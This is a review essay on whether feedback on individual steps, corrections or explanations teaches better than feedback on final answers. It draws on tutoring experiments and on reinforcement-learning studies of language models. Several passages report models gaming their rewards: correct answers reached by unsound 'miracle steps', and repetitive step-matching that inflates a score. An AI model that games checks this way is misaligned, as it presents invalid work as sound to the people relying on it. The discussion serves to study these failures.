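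VanLehn and colleagues later directly compared feedback on each step with feedback on the whole answer in a university course on modelling. In 2019, 23 students with low scores on a preliminary test used a program that marked the parts of each equation red or green. In 2020, 42 students with similarly low scores had the same lectures and examples and nearly the same problems, but their program judged only the complete set of equations. On a test that gave no feedback on correctness, the students with step feedback improved about twice as much, a difference of 0.84 standard deviations.

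This supports step feedback, but the researchers did not assign students to the two programs at random, and the tests ran on different software. They also left out five students from the 2019 group, one who had skipped most of the exercises and four who did not use the taught method on the test, but report no such exclusions for 2020. The step-based program also filled in the correct entry after a third mistake, so it gave students some correct answers as well as showing them where their errors were.

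Making feedback finer than a single step seems to add little. One physics tutor gave students a written explanation when they made a conceptual error, and researchers replaced the text with a dialogue. In three small studies where the dialogue covered the same content as the text, it did no better. Seven experiments on explaining physics in words found no advantage for human tutors over a step-based program, except when students new to physics used material written for students who had already taken it. VanLehn concludes that the benefit levels off once feedback reaches individual steps. This makes sense if step feedback works mainly by shortening the search for a mistake, since a student who knows which step is wrong has little left to search.

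Step feedback also requires someone to know what good steps look like. In *Intelligent tutoring systems (ITS) for online learning* (2012), VanLehn contrasts two essay questions. A program can check an essay on why the sky is blue, because experts can list the points it should make. Nobody can anticipate the steps of an argument about why the blues are popular, so the program can help with that essay only on things like grammar.

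### One letter or a group of four

Tutoring systems show students where an error is, but they also give hints and corrections. In *Feedback Effects in the Acquisition of a Hierarchical Skill*, Corrigan-Halpern and Ohlsson (2002) limited feedback to whether answers were right or wrong. Their 94 students learned a letter pattern such as MKNPPNKMNLOQQOLN, in which the second four letters reverse the first four, and the last eight repeat the first eight one place further along the alphabet. In each of 12 rounds, students studied the pattern in different letters for 20 seconds, then filled in 15 boxes to reproduce it starting from M.

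One group of students saw "wrong" under single incorrect letters. Another saw "wrong" under any set of four letters that contained a mistake. The other two groups saw only "correct", one under single letters and the other under sets of four. Each message appeared only 75 percent of the times it was due, so students could not safely assume that a missing message meant the opposite.

Students who saw "wrong" under single letters did best, and those who saw it under groups of four did worst. Students who saw "correct" came in between, with no reliable difference between single letters and groups of four. On average, neither word was better, and neither was feedback on one letter or on four, so the effect came from the combination of word and number of letters.

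The search for errors explains this well. When "wrong" appears under four letters, 15 combinations of right and wrong letters are possible, compared with only one under a single letter. "Correct" under four letters means all four are right, so there is nothing to search for. But students who typed the right letter often knew it already, which the researchers suggest is why "correct" under a single letter taught them less than "wrong" did.

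In a fuller account, *Feedback and Transfer in the Acquisition of Cognitive Skills* (2003), Ohlsson stresses that all messages appeared together after the student had finished an attempt. The groups given feedback on single letters therefore got it no sooner than the others, so the result concerns the location of errors rather than the timing of feedback. The report also describes an experiment in which 104 students saw both "correct" and "wrong" messages. Showing 75 percent of the messages instead of 25 percent improved learning when they concerned single letters and harmed it when they concerned groups of four. Ohlsson suggests that students couldn't interpret several errors at once in the 45 seconds available without being told which letters were wrong.

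The experiment with separate "correct" and "wrong" groups gives little sign that students who knew where their errors were learned something more general. The differences between groups persisted when the feedback stopped, and also when students had to start the pattern from T, which changed every letter. But the average score hardly fell between these two tests, from 9.4 letters to 9.2, and the drop was about equal in all groups. Ohlsson concludes that the groups had learned different amounts and that each could transfer what it had learned. Both tests came straight after practice, so the experiment provides no evidence about retention.

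### Wrong answers and wrong steps in language models

One of the word problems that Uesato and colleagues used was to work out how many face masks a man uses in two days if he goes out three times a day and changes his mask twice each time. A model trained on final answers correctly multiplied 3 by 2 and then 6 by 2 to get 12, but it also wrote that the man "goes out 6 face masks every day" and that there are "2 days in a day". The researchers picked this as an especially bad example, but correct answers with faulty reasoning were common enough to measure.

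| How the model learned | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|
| Final answers only | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Rewards from a scorer trained on answers | 13.8% | 5.5% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a scorer trained on answers | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Imitation, then rewards from a scorer trained on steps | 12.9% | 3.8% |

In the first two rows, the models produced 96 solutions per problem and gave their most common answer. In the other rows, the scorer also helped choose the answer.

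The gap in wrong steps between the first two rows does not show that locating errors helps, because the second model imitated complete human solutions and received no feedback on its own steps. The last two rows come closer to testing this. One scorer learned from answers and from 1,560 solutions in which people had marked the first major mistake, while the other learned from answers alone. Training a policy with the scorer that had learned from the marks gave no advantage on either measure, but small differences here can't be interpreted because people disagreed about steps.

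The scorer trained on answers had apparently learned to check steps anyway. Its verdicts matched the human step labels 85 percent of the time, but matched the answer labels it was trained on only 77 percent. Uesato and colleagues suspect that the scorer found it easier to recognise a sound step than to work out the answer. They warn that this may depend on the subject, because wrong steps in school mathematics rarely lead to right answers.

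Step feedback also did not improve transfer in this study. On pre-algebra problems from another collection, all the models got between 60 and 70 percent wrong, with no clear trend by type of supervision.

### Harder problems and more labels

Lightman and colleagues used a stronger model, harder problems and far more step labels. They tested how well a scorer could rank finished solutions and did not train the policy with reinforcement learning.

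The scorer trained on steps picked a right answer for 78.2 percent of problems, compared with 72.4 percent for the scorer trained on answers and 69.6 percent for taking the most common answer. The advantage of step labels grew as the scorers had more solutions to choose from. A larger collection contains more wrong solutions that look convincing, and a scorer has to reject all of them to find a right one.

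Lightman and colleagues attribute the result to feedback that shows where the error is. Most attempts at hard problems fail, so learning that another one failed adds little information. If 95 percent of attempts are wrong, learning that an attempt is wrong provides only 0.07 bits, where one bit is the information gained from a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. If the attempt has ten steps and the first error is equally likely to be in any of them, learning which step contains it adds 3.3 bits. Feedback that showed exactly where something was wrong also worked best in the letter experiment.

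But the large scorers had trained on different data. The step-trained scorer used solutions labelled by people, mainly wrong ones that an earlier scorer had rated highly, while the answer-trained scorer used a random selection about ten times as large. To remove this difference, Lightman and colleagues trained small scorers on identical solutions and used the large step-trained scorer to produce some of the labels. One small scorer trained on labels for individual steps, another on the large scorer's single label for each whole solution, and a third only on a check of the final answer.

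This design separates the two weaknesses of outcome feedback. Verdicts on whole solutions worked better than answer checks, which the researchers attribute to the large scorer being able to reject right answers reached by wrong reasoning. Verdicts on individual steps worked better still. The same large scorer supplied both kinds of verdict, so the further gain came from knowing where the errors were. This is the clearest evidence from the AI experiments that locating errors helps, although the teacher was a model and the learners were scorers.

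The results by subject on new examinations fit this account. On 45 calculus questions, the scorer trained on steps chose a right answer 86.7 percent of the time. The scorer trained on answers did so 68.9 percent of the time, while taking the most common answer was right 80 percent of the time. The scorer trained on answers also did worse than the most common answer in chemistry and physics, though not on competition mathematics. It may have relied on signs of success that did not carry over to these examinations, but each subject had only 45 to 84 questions.

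Lightman and colleagues think the amount of step feedback explains why Uesato and colleagues found so little benefit. In the Lightman group's own small experiments, a little step feedback worked about as well as a lot of outcome feedback, and step feedback did better when both had the same number of solutions.

### Training a small model on reference steps

In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) did train the policy by reinforcement learning, using a model with half a billion weights and the same kind of word problems that Uesato and colleagues used. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or rewards that a program can check.) The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in a reference solution, with a penalty for solutions more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. The researchers compared this reward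 with a reward for the final answer and three mixtures of the two.

| Weight on steps and answer | Right answers on 1,319 problems | Valid reasoning on 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| Steps only | 63.7% | 10 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 61.1% | 27 |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 57.4% | not reported |
| 0.1 and 0.9 | 49.3% | not reported |
| Answer only | 53.8% | 18 |

The model rewarded for steps alone gave the most right answers, ten percentage points more than the model rewarded for answers alone, but the fewest valid solutions. Its solutions differed from the reference length by 6.5 steps on average, compared with 3.6 for the model rewarded for answers alone, and they often repeated or contradicted themselves. In the abstract, Palandye and colleagues credit it with more valid steps and with solutions closer to the reference in length, which is the opposite of what they measured. With only 45 problems, the difference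 between 10 and 18 valid solutions could be chance, but the difference between 10 and 27 probably isn't.

A reward based on the share of a model's steps that match a reference solution doesn't require those steps to form an argument. Suppose the reference solution has four steps, and two of the model's four steps match it. The model scores 2/4. If it repeats both matching steps and the program counts the repeats, it scores 4/6, and six steps are still within the length limit.

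Matching a reference also differs from judging whether a step is valid. To price an 80-dollar coat at 15 percent off, a reference might calculate the 12-dollar discount and subtract it. A pupil who works out that 85 percent remains and multiplies 80 by 0.85 is equally right, but the number 85 appears nowhere in the reference. Rewarding matches teaches a small model which intermediate numbers to produce, and this apparently helped it reach the answer. The result is weaker evidence about feedback that locates mistakes in a model's own reasoning. The best balance came from giving the final answer a weight of 0.1, which lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and nearly tripled the number of valid solutions.

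### Right answers reached by invalid leaps

Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, examined what a model learns when only its answers are rewarded. They collected correct answers that a four-billion-parameter model had reached through unsound reasoning, and sorted the faults into six types. One is numerical coincidence, as in the same cancelled 6 in 16/64, and another is dividing by x without checking that x is not zero. They studied the "miracle step" most closely, where the right expression appears with no steps leading to it.

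In one case, the model had to find all pairs of functions that satisfy an equation. After two wrong guesses, it suddenly proposed the correct pair, f(n) = n and g(n) = 1, checked it only for n = 1, and declared it the only solution. A grader who looked only at the final answer would give this full marks.

Mang and colleagues suspected that the model sometimes had the answer before it started reasoning. They made it answer each problem without any working and collected its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83 percent of the problems on which the model had made a miracle step, compared with 63 percent of those on which its reasoning had other faults. A natural explanation is that the model memorized the problems in earlier training, and there are too many possible answers for lucky guessing to be likely, but the researchers say the link is only a correlation.

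Two stronger models from 2025, GPT-5 and o4-mini, also made such leaps and similar errors. They were tested on 32 problems chosen because the small model had solved them only by unsound means. GPT-5 had faulty working in 4 of its 29 right answers, and o4-mini in 12 of its 25. These rates are much higher than they would be on ordinary problems because of how the problems were chosen.

To discourage unsound solutions, the researchers had a strong model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, write a rubric for each training problem. A rubric might require a solution to check the conditions for an operation, or to prove a general claim instead of testing a few cases. Each rubric had to accept any valid method. A smaller model learned to apply the rubrics and scored each solution from 0 to 10, and this score replaced the reward for a right answer.

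In the test solutions, miracle steps fell from 175 to 50, and unchecked conditions from 232 to 113. Errors that did not affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, which Mang and colleagues attribute to longer and more detailed working. They also gave both models 1,024 attempts at each problem from the 2024 AIME. The share of problems with at least one fully sound solution rose from 26.7 to 62.6 percent, while the share with at least one correct answer rose from 57.9 to 83.9 percent, so the gain came partly from finding answers and partly from justifying them.

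Gemini wrote the rubrics, scored the examples that trained the smaller judge, and decided which test solutions were sound. In human checks, it agreed well with experts and did not favour the model trained on rubrics. However, the researchers acknowledge that they can't tell how much of the improvement came from the rubrics and how much from Gemini's ability.

The rubric reward is process feedback in that it judges the reasoning, but the policy receives only one number for the whole solution, which doesn't identify the step that lost marks. So the drop in miracle steps came from withholding credit for unsound work, not from showing where the errors were. A teacher could do the same for 16/64 by writing "1/4, but no marks for the method". After enough such marks the pupil would probably stop crossing out digits, but she would have to work out for herself what the teacher objected to.

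### Networks that learn to carry out algorithms

Neural networks trained to carry out classical algorithms are a contrary case. *The CLRS Algorithmic Reasoning Benchmark* (Veličković et al., 2022) covers 30 algorithms from a standard textbook, including methods for sorting lists and finding shortest paths. For each training example, it provides the correct result and "hints", which are the algorithm's intermediate states. Researchers typically train a network on inputs with up to 16 items and test it on inputs with 64.

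In *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning Without Intermediate Supervision* (2023), Rodionov and Prokhorenkova trained networks only on inputs and results. These networks were competitive with networks trained on hints, and on several tasks, including sorting, they achieved the best results up to that time. A program generates the hints, which specify every step and contain no errors of judgement, so detailed step supervision should have helped here if it always improves generalisation. The researchers also improved the networks' design and added a training objective that needs no hints, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of removing hints. It does show that networks can perform well on larger inputs without supervised steps.

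One plausible reason is that hints force the network to follow a particular procedure. Bubble sort, for example, compares neighbouring items one pair at a time. A network that processes all items at once could instead count, for each item, how many others are smaller, which gives its place in the sorted list. Training on bubble sort's steps penalises this simpler solution.

A step that looks nearly perfect in training can also be too unreliable for larger inputs, because longer procedures give errors more chances to accumulate. A full run of bubble sort makes 120 comparisons for 16 items and 2,016 for 64. A network that gets each comparison right 99.9 percent of the time, independently of the others, would complete the shorter run without error 89 percent of the time and the longer one 13 percent of the time.

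Hints can help when a network learns from them what a step depends on. Bevilacqua and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, noticed that an algorithm often takes the same next step on many inputs. They used the hints to construct such inputs and trained the network to treat them alike, which improved results on larger inputs by up to three times. Seeing the same step across varied inputs narrows down which features of the input matter, which copying the step on one input does not do.

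### Why the results differ

The benefit of step labels depends partly on how well the final answer already indicates whether the steps were right. On primary-school word problems, wrong steps usually produce wrong answers, and a scorer trained on answers learned to recognise wrong steps. Step labels helped more on competition problems, where solutions are longer and most attempts fail. More answer labels do not help when a model can reach right answers by recall or coincidence, as Mang and colleagues found.

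A wrong answer also gets the same label whether it came from a small slip or complete confusion. In *Guiding Through Complexity*, He, Yin and Peng (2025) trained models on solutions from imperfect teachers. They kept the share of wrong final answers the same and varied how many of the steps were wrong. This alone could change accuracy on competition-style problems by 30 percent. Solutions to hard problems could be better training material than flawless solutions to easier parts of those problems, even when 90 percent of the hard-problem solutions had wrong answers. When a solution goes wrong only in its last line, outcome feedback discourages the good steps along with the bad one.

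The source of the step labels also matters. Lightman and colleagues' human labellers could approve any valid route. The algorithm hints and the reference calculations of Palandye and colleagues each specified one route, so a learner could lose credit for a valid alternative. Single-route labels are useful if the learner needs that route and can follow it, as in the parity problem in the previous section, where a network can't feasibly find the answer without the intermediate results. They are less useful if the network has a better way of solving the task, or if small errors multiply over longer inputs.

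The value of locating errors, by itself, remains largely untested for policies. A direct experiment would start two copies of a model with the same judge and attempts. One copy would receive a single verdict on the soundness of each solution, and the other would also receive rewards based on the position of the first error. Lightman and colleagues made this comparison for scorers. Palandye and colleagues changed both what the reward measured and how finely it was divided, and Mang and colleagues changed the standard of judgement without locating the errors.

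## Feedback that gives a verdict, a correction or a reason

A teacher who spots a bad step can mark it wrong, correct it or explain the mistake. Research on which of these teaches most appears to conflict. Reviews of hundreds of studies find that more informative feedback works better on average. But in a series of training experiments, more specific feedback helped during practice and then lost its advantage, or left trainees less able to cope when things went wrong.

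### What the averages measure

*The Power of Feedback Revisited* (Wisniewski, Zierer and Hattie, 2020) combined 994 results from 435 studies of feedback in education. On average, feedback improved outcomes by 0.48 standard deviations, but the effect varied widely with the type of feedback.

| Type of feedback | Number of results | Average effect |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards or punishments | 39 | 0.24 |
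| Corrective | 238 | 0.46 |
| High-information | 42 | 0.99 |

If scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.24 moves an average student to the 59th percentile of the comparison group, and an effect of 0.99 moves her to the 84th. Wisniewski and colleagues conclude that feedback works better the more information it contains, and suggest that students gain most when they learn why they made a mistake and how to avoid it next time.

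The categories don't quite test that. A study counted as "high-information" if students received corrective feedback and information about self-regulation, meaning how they managed their attention, emotions or motivation while learning. Explaining that digits are not factors would not qualify by itself, but correcting the pupil and telling her that she tends to rush once she sees two matching digits probably would.

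The three averages also come from different studies, which the researchers sorted by reading abstracts. Studies that only compared students before and after feedback averaged an effect of 0.63, while those with a control group averaged 0.42. Journal articles reported larger effects than dissertations, 0.49 against 0.36. If the high-information studies more often lacked a control group, for example, part of their larger effect would come from their design. So the 0.99 average is good evidence that some forms of high-information feedback work well, but much weaker evidence that adding a reason to a correction doubles its effect.

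An older meta-analysis, Kluger and DeNisi's *The effects of feedback interventions on performance* (1996), is less encouraging. It covers 607 comparisons and is mostly remembered for their average gain of 0.41 standard deviations, but feedback lowered performance in more than a third of them. Kluger and DeNisi's short later article, *Feedback Interventions*, describes how psychologists came to overlook such results. An influential 1956 review cited Sidney Pressey's finding that his self-scoring device usually improved learning, but left out his finding that it sometimes reduced learning, for instance of Russian vocabulary.

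They also question the belief that more specific feedback is always better. This belief follows from psychologist Edward Thorndike's "law of effect", which says that reward strengthens a right response and punishment weakens a wrong one. Aiming either more precisely should therefore make it work better, but some data contradict this. Other researchers then proposed that a moderate amount of detail works best, but the evidence for that was also inconsistent.

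Kluger and DeNisi's explanation is that people compare feedback with a goal and try to close the gap, but only if they are attending to that gap, and feedback can shift their attention from the task to themselves. Feedback that included praise or destructive criticism had less favourable effects than feedback without either. Feedback also helped less on complex or unfamiliar tasks, where people probably needed it most.

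This theory mainly concerns motivation, and Kluger and DeNisi leave learning processes aside. It also has no obvious counterpart in reinforcement learning, where nothing makes a model feel judged. Reinforcement learning follows Thorndike's law almost literally, so his prediction about specificity may hold better for language models than for people.

### More help in practice, less practice at recovering

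Averages over such different studies can't show how the level of detail in feedback affects people doing the same task. In *Feedback specificity, exploration, and learning*, Goodman, Wood and Hendrickx (2004) varied that detail, then tested people later and on a modified task. More specific feedback improved performance during practice, but the benefit didn't last or carry over to the modified task. People who received more specific feedback also explored less during practice.

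Goodman and colleagues report that the advantage disappeared, and they suggest that people given different levels of detail may have learned in different but equally beneficial ways. This result doesn't show that specific feedback harms transfer, though people often read it that way.

Later the same year, Goodman and Wood (2004), in *Feedback specificity, learning opportunities, and learning*, found evidence of actual harm. More specific feedback made people better at responding to their own good performance but worse at responding to their own poor performance. The study measured what they had learned in each case separately, and a single overall score could have hidden both effects.

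Practice under specific feedback may go too smoothly, which would explain the difference. Suppose a trainee managing a simulated factory gives a worker an unsuitable job. If she is told only that output is low, she has to find the cause, and she may move the wrong worker and make things worse before they improve. If she is told that the job assignment is at fault, she has less to search. If she is told which job to give the worker, she can fix the problem at once. She then spends most of her practice running a factory that works well, so she learns little about how to rescue a failing one.

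Goodman and Wood found partial support for this account. The opportunities trainees had during practice explained part of the benefit for responding to good performance. The account also predicts that missed opportunities explain the harm, but they report mediation only for the benefit.

Goodman, Wood and Chen (2011), in *Feedback specificity, information processing, and transfer of training*, had 48 trainees think aloud while working on a computer simulation called Furniture Factory, to observe their reasoning. Trainees with less specific feedback reasoned more explicitly and encountered more of the challenging parts of the task. Transfer depended on the combination of explicit reasoning and exposure to those challenging parts, and the groups differed in which aspects of the task they had learned.

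This study of 48 people is weak evidence for a complicated explanation. Even a simple comparison of two groups of 24 would need a true difference of about 0.8 standard deviations to have an 80 percent chance of reaching the usual threshold for significance, and this study tested a chain of effects that included an interaction. The researchers controlled the level of feedback but not how much each trainee reasoned, so a third factor, such as confidence, might have affected both the reasoning and the later performance.

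Two studies by other researchers are partly consistent with this account. In *The Effect of Feedback Specificity in a Virtual Training Environment* (Johnson, Priest-Walker and colleagues, 2012), people practised search procedures over several missions. Everyone received a score after each mission, while one group also received general comments and another received detailed ones. The group with detailed comments improved fastest during practice. In *The Interactive Effects of Goal Orientation and Feedback Specificity on Task Performance* (Davis, 2005), 90 management students received feedback of low, moderate or high specificity in a decision-making simulation. The effect of specificity depended on how strongly a student was oriented towards learning. Trainees who want to understand a task may look for the reason behind a correction even when they could simply obey it.

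### An explanation against the right answer

The two sets of results may differ because of what the extra detail does for the learner. If it makes an inference for her, she may be unable to make it herself later, but if it gives her a principle, it may help her with problems she hasn't seen. A pupil who is told that 12/24 is 1/2 can repeat the answer when she meets 12/24 again. That answer won't help her with 13/39, where striking out the threes gives 1/9, but the remark about digits and factors could lead her to 1/3.

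*Explanation feedback is better than correct answer feedback for promoting transfer* (Butler, Godbole and Marsh, 2012) reports two experiments in which people read prose passages and answered short questions about the concepts in them. After each question, they received the right answer, an explanation of it, or nothing. Two days later they answered the old questions again, along with new ones that required them to transfer the same concepts.

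Explanations worked no better than right answers on the repeated questions, but they worked better on the new ones. Butler and colleagues think earlier research had found so little benefit from going beyond the right answer because most of those studies ended by repeating the original questions, where memorising the answer works as well as understanding it.

The experiments lasted two days and dealt with concepts from a text. Learning to carry out a long procedure may be different. A tutor for high-school genetics gives a harder test, because the students already knew most of the principles and had to learn how to reason with them.

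### Explanations from a tutor and reasoning by the student

*Enhancing Robust Learning Through Problem Solving in the Genetics Cognitive Tutor*, by Corbett, MacLaren and colleagues, describes a task in which students read a family tree that marks who has a rare trait. The student chooses from one menu whether the trait is dominant or recessive, and from another whether its gene lies on the X chromosome or on an ordinary chromosome, called an autosome. Each menu also offers "cannot be determined".

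Suppose a daughter has the trait and neither parent does. If the trait were dominant, the parent who passed it on would have it too, so it must be recessive. If the gene were on the X chromosome, she would have needed a copy from her father. A man has only one X chromosome, so he would have the trait himself. The trait must therefore be recessive and autosomal.

A student can choose the right inheritance pattern without understanding why it is right. She can memorise that an affected daughter with unaffected parents means "autosomal recessive", or click through the three options until the tutoring program accepts one. All the reasoning that justifies the answer belongs between two menu choices, so a program that marks only the choices gives no feedback on it.

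Corbett and colleagues assigned 64 students at random to four kinds of practice, all of which took about 25 minutes:

- Plain practice consisted of 78 ordinary problems, with the program marking each choice.
- Students with enhanced feedback had the same 78 problems. For the first 20, after each right choice, the program also highlighted the relevant part of the family tree and explained why the choice was right.
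- A third group alternated between solving problems and choosing explanations, from menus, for solved examples. They then had 18 ordinary problems.
- Students with scaffolded reasoning began with six problems in which they went through all four modes of inheritance. For each mode, they entered the genes that the parents and child would need and judged whether the child could have inherited hers. They also had 18 ordinary problems.

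The program marked every step and offered hints in all four conditions. The next day, all the students learned a harder skill, calculating the probability that someone carries a hidden copy of a gene. They also took a test on the original skill.

| Percent correct | Plain practice | Enhanced feedback | Explaining examples | Scaffolded reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original skill, before practice | 43 | 41 | 49 | 47 |
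| Original skill, just after | 48 | 53 | 56 | 47 |
| Transfer problems | 47 | 44 | 46 | 54 |
| New skill, before tutoring | 34 | 19 | 31 | 36 |
| New skill, after tutoring | 52 | 40 | 61 | 60 |
| Original skill, next day | 48 | 50 or just under | 50 | 53 |

Students who received explanations improved most on ordinary problems, by 12 points, but did worst on transfer and on the new skill. Students who worked through the reasoning did not improve on ordinary problems immediately after practice but had the best transfer score.

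The second day's tutoring gave a similar ranking. The scaffolded group got 58 percent of steps right on the first try and asked for hints on 19 percent. The enhanced-feedback group got 41 percent right and asked for hints on 41 percent. On both measures, the differences among the four conditions were statistically significant, as was the combined result for transfer, the new skill and retention. The differences in transfer alone were not significant, and with only 64 students the individual scores are rough. On the next day's test of the original skill, the enhanced-feedback group scored 49 percent, one point higher than the plain-practice group, so enhanced feedback did not cause unusual forgetting.

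The tutor's explanations did supply a principle, so this result counts against the idea that supplying one is enough. Corbett and colleagues suspect that the students learned to spot patterns in the family trees and attach conclusions to them without learning the reasoning. All four groups had averaged between 86 and 92 percent on a preliminary test of how traits are inherited, so the explanations probably contained little that was new to them. The students lacked practice in using this knowledge to rule out possibilities. Each explanation also appeared after the student had made the right choice, when she no longer needed to use it.

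Scaffolded reasoning also gave students very detailed feedback. They filled in many small steps and learned immediately whether each was right, so this experiment doesn't support the view that detail itself undermines learning. The program broke the argument into steps, but students still had to make each inference, whereas in the enhanced-feedback condition the program made the inferences and displayed them.

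Butler and colleagues' readers had a different need. When someone has misunderstood a concept, an explanation can give her knowledge she lacks and can use on the next question. The fraction pupil might need either kind of help. If she has never heard that cancelling works only on factors, a sentence explaining this could change how she treats every fraction. If she can recite the rule but still strikes out digits, she needs to practise finding a common factor and dividing by it, with different numbers.

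### Asking learners to explain

The group that explained solved examples was doing a form of self-explanation, in which learners give the reasons for a step instead of reading them. This should help if what matters is that learners make the inferences themselves. The group scored only 46 percent on transfer, against 47 percent for plain practice. On the new skill, it scored higher than the plain-practice group after tutoring, 61 percent against 52, but Corbett and colleagues found no clear advantage overall.

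The menus may be one reason, because choosing an explanation from a short list demands less than producing one, and a student can pick the option that sounds right. The examples also showed which part of the family tree held the clue, so students didn't have to find it. Scaffolded reasoning made it harder to succeed by recognizing a plausible answer, because students had to enter the genes for each family member under each mode of inheritance.

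Results from other tutoring studies are also mixed. Corbett and colleagues report that solved examples in computer tutors usually save time but rarely improve scores over problem solving alone. In one exception, the program gradually withdrew the examples as each student improved. Two studies found better retention, and another project found better conceptual transfer in one of its two experiments. Solved examples may add little to scores partly because a good tutor already prevents much of the fruitless searching that they spare a student who works alone.

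A request for an explanation helps only if the learner has to reason to answer it. The same caution applies to a language model that writes a justification for every step.

### Scores, targets and critiques for language models

A person can mark an answer wrong, correct it or explain the mistake, and developers can give a language model something close to each. The simplest feedback is a single score. A right-or-wrong verdict on an attempt carries at most one bit of information, and a score with five levels carries at most 2.3 bits. Scores can also be "dense", giving the model credit for partial progress. Some dense rewards score a solution at several points, while others give one graded score to the whole. Both kinds indicate that some attempts or steps were better than others, but not what the model should have written.

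A token-by-token target is much more specific. A second model, the teacher, assigns a probability to every possible next token at each point in the policy's attempt, and training moves the policy's probabilities towards the teacher's. If the policy has written "12/24, so I", the teacher might favour "divide" over "strike". This is the nearest equivalent to a tutor supplying the right step, and it happens thousands of times in one solution. In self-distillation, the teacher can be the same model as the policy, with a correct solution in its context.

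A written critique could contain the reason, but it can change the weights only through a training objective. The policy could read the critique and try again, and training could then favour the better attempt, but the policy would still have to turn the advice into a solution. Alternatively, a copy of the model that has read the critique could supply token targets for one that has not, but most of the reason may then reach the weights only as a long list of corrections. A score can lose the reason too. Mang and colleagues used detailed rubrics, but the policy received only a single number.

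### Whether dense rewards narrow the search

Trainees in Goodman and colleagues' study explored less when they received more specific feedback. Exploration matters more directly for language models, because a reward can only strengthen methods the model tries. Two experiments from 2026 measured whether dense rewards narrow or widen the range of methods a model tries.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained a model with 7 billion weights on a single problem from the 2025 AIME. It asks for the number of pairs of integers x and y between −100 and 100 that satisfy

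12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

The left side factors into (4x − 3y)(3x + 2y), so one factor must be zero. The first gives the 51 pairs (3k, 4k), with k from −25 to 25. The second gives the 67 pairs (2k, −3k), with k from −33 to 33. Both lists contain (0, 0), so the total is 51 + 67 − 1 = 117.

Before training, the model found this answer in 3.9 percent of attempts. Rewarding it for the right answer raised that to only 10.2 percent. Clay and colleagues then had a second language model look for five components of a correct solution and give more credit as the first model reached more of them. With this partial credit, the first model's success rate rose to 92.2 percent. Some of its solutions combined partial steps into valid routes that differed from the researchers' own, so the partial credit had done more than make one known derivation more frequent.

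Clay and colleagues acknowledge that the conditions were ideal. They built the reward for this one problem and tested the model on the same problem. A model that reaches 117 nine times out of ten might still fail to count the solutions of a slightly different equation.

Partial credit can rise even when a model never solves the problem. The researchers first trained another version of the model away from the correct answer until it stopped giving that answer at all. Under the dense, step-by-step reward, its average score then rose steadily to about 0.6, but it still never solved the problem.

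In a simpler task, the model had to produce an exact film quotation. The dense reward depended on edit distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. With this reward, a small model's success rate rose from about 0.5 percent to nearly 50 percent, compared with 10 percent when only exact matches counted. But a model that had already practised the quotation produced fewer exact matches with the dense reward than with the exact-match reward. A near miss already receives most of the dense reward, so correcting the last few characters adds little.

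Xiang, Setlur and colleagues (2026), in *ExpRL*, compared several kinds of feedback made from the same material, on a more realistic scale. They collected hard mathematics problems that a 4-billion-weight model had failed to solve in 64 attempts each, together with written solutions. In the ExpRL method, the model being trained never sees these solutions. A copy of the original model compares each attempt with the written solution and scores it from 1 to 5, and the score is then rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

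In one variant, the whole attempt gets one score. In the other, the judge scores the attempt at several points, and each stretch of reasoning gets credit for the change in score. The opening stretch instead gets its own score minus the final score. If the successive scores are 0.25, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.75, the credits are −0.5, +0.25, 0 and +0.25. This formula keeps the opening from dominating the update, but it also penalizes the opening whenever the final score is higher, which seems strange when the opening was a useful first step.

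Other copies of the model learned from a reward for the final answer, from imitation of the written solutions, or from token targets supplied by a copy that could read the solution. All of them were then trained again, with a reward only for right answers. The averages below give equal weight to four sets of competition problems not used in training.

| First stage of training | Right in one attempt | Right at least once in 16 | Right in one attempt after second stage |
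|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.5% | 68.4% | not reported |
| Imitating written solutions | 4.8% | 30.0% | 24.7% |
| Reward for final answers | 44.0% | 69.0% | 48.2% |
| Token-by-token targets | 41.8% | 67.4% | 48.8% |
| One dense score per attempt | 46.4% | 71.0% | 51.9% |
| Dense scores along the attempt | 46.6% | 70.3% | 51.3% |

The middle column roughly measures the range of approaches a model tries, because a model that tries several approaches in 16 attempts is more likely to find a good one than a model that repeats the same one. By this measure, dense scores widened the range, but only by two or three points. Scoring the reasoning at several stages worked no better than giving the whole attempt one score. The benefit therefore seems to have come from partial credit, which distinguishes promising failures from hopeless ones, rather than from showing where in the attempt the progress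 occurred. However, the two variants used different update rules, so the comparison is not exact.

Token targets, the most specific form of feedback on the model's own attempts, slightly reduced both first-stage figures. Xiang and colleagues attribute this to the teacher having seen the solution, which makes its predictions very different from the policy's, so its corrections push the policy toward steps it can't yet produce reliably. Imitation did far worse, but the written solutions also differed greatly in style from the model's own reasoning, so this result is weak evidence about the effect of specificity alone.

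Varied wording does not reliably indicate a variety of useful methods. The researchers tracked entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy fell fastest with rewards for final answers and stayed much higher with dense scores and with token targets. Token targets also made the model check and correct itself more often, but did not help it find more solutions in 16 attempts.

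Results were mixed for a larger model, with 8 billion weights, that Xiang and colleagues trained on mathematics, science and programming. Its chance of solving a mathematics problem at least once in 16 attempts rose from 41.8 to 52.6 percent with rewards for final answers, and to 53.8 percent with dense scores. On two of the four mathematics tests, rewards for final answers gave the wider range. They also worked better for programming, where the model solved 55 percent of problems in one attempt, compared with 42 percent under dense scores. A program either passes its tests or fails them, and two correct programs can look very different, so similarity to a written solution is a poor sign of progress.

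Dense scores also depend on a judge that can recognise progress. On mathematics, the 4-billion-weight judge misclassified 17.8 percent of attempts when it had the problem's written solution, averaging its error rates on right and wrong attempts. The average rose to 39.2 percent without a solution and 50.4 percent, about what guessing would give, with a solution to a different problem. A judge with 0.6 billion weights did little better than guessing even with the right solution.

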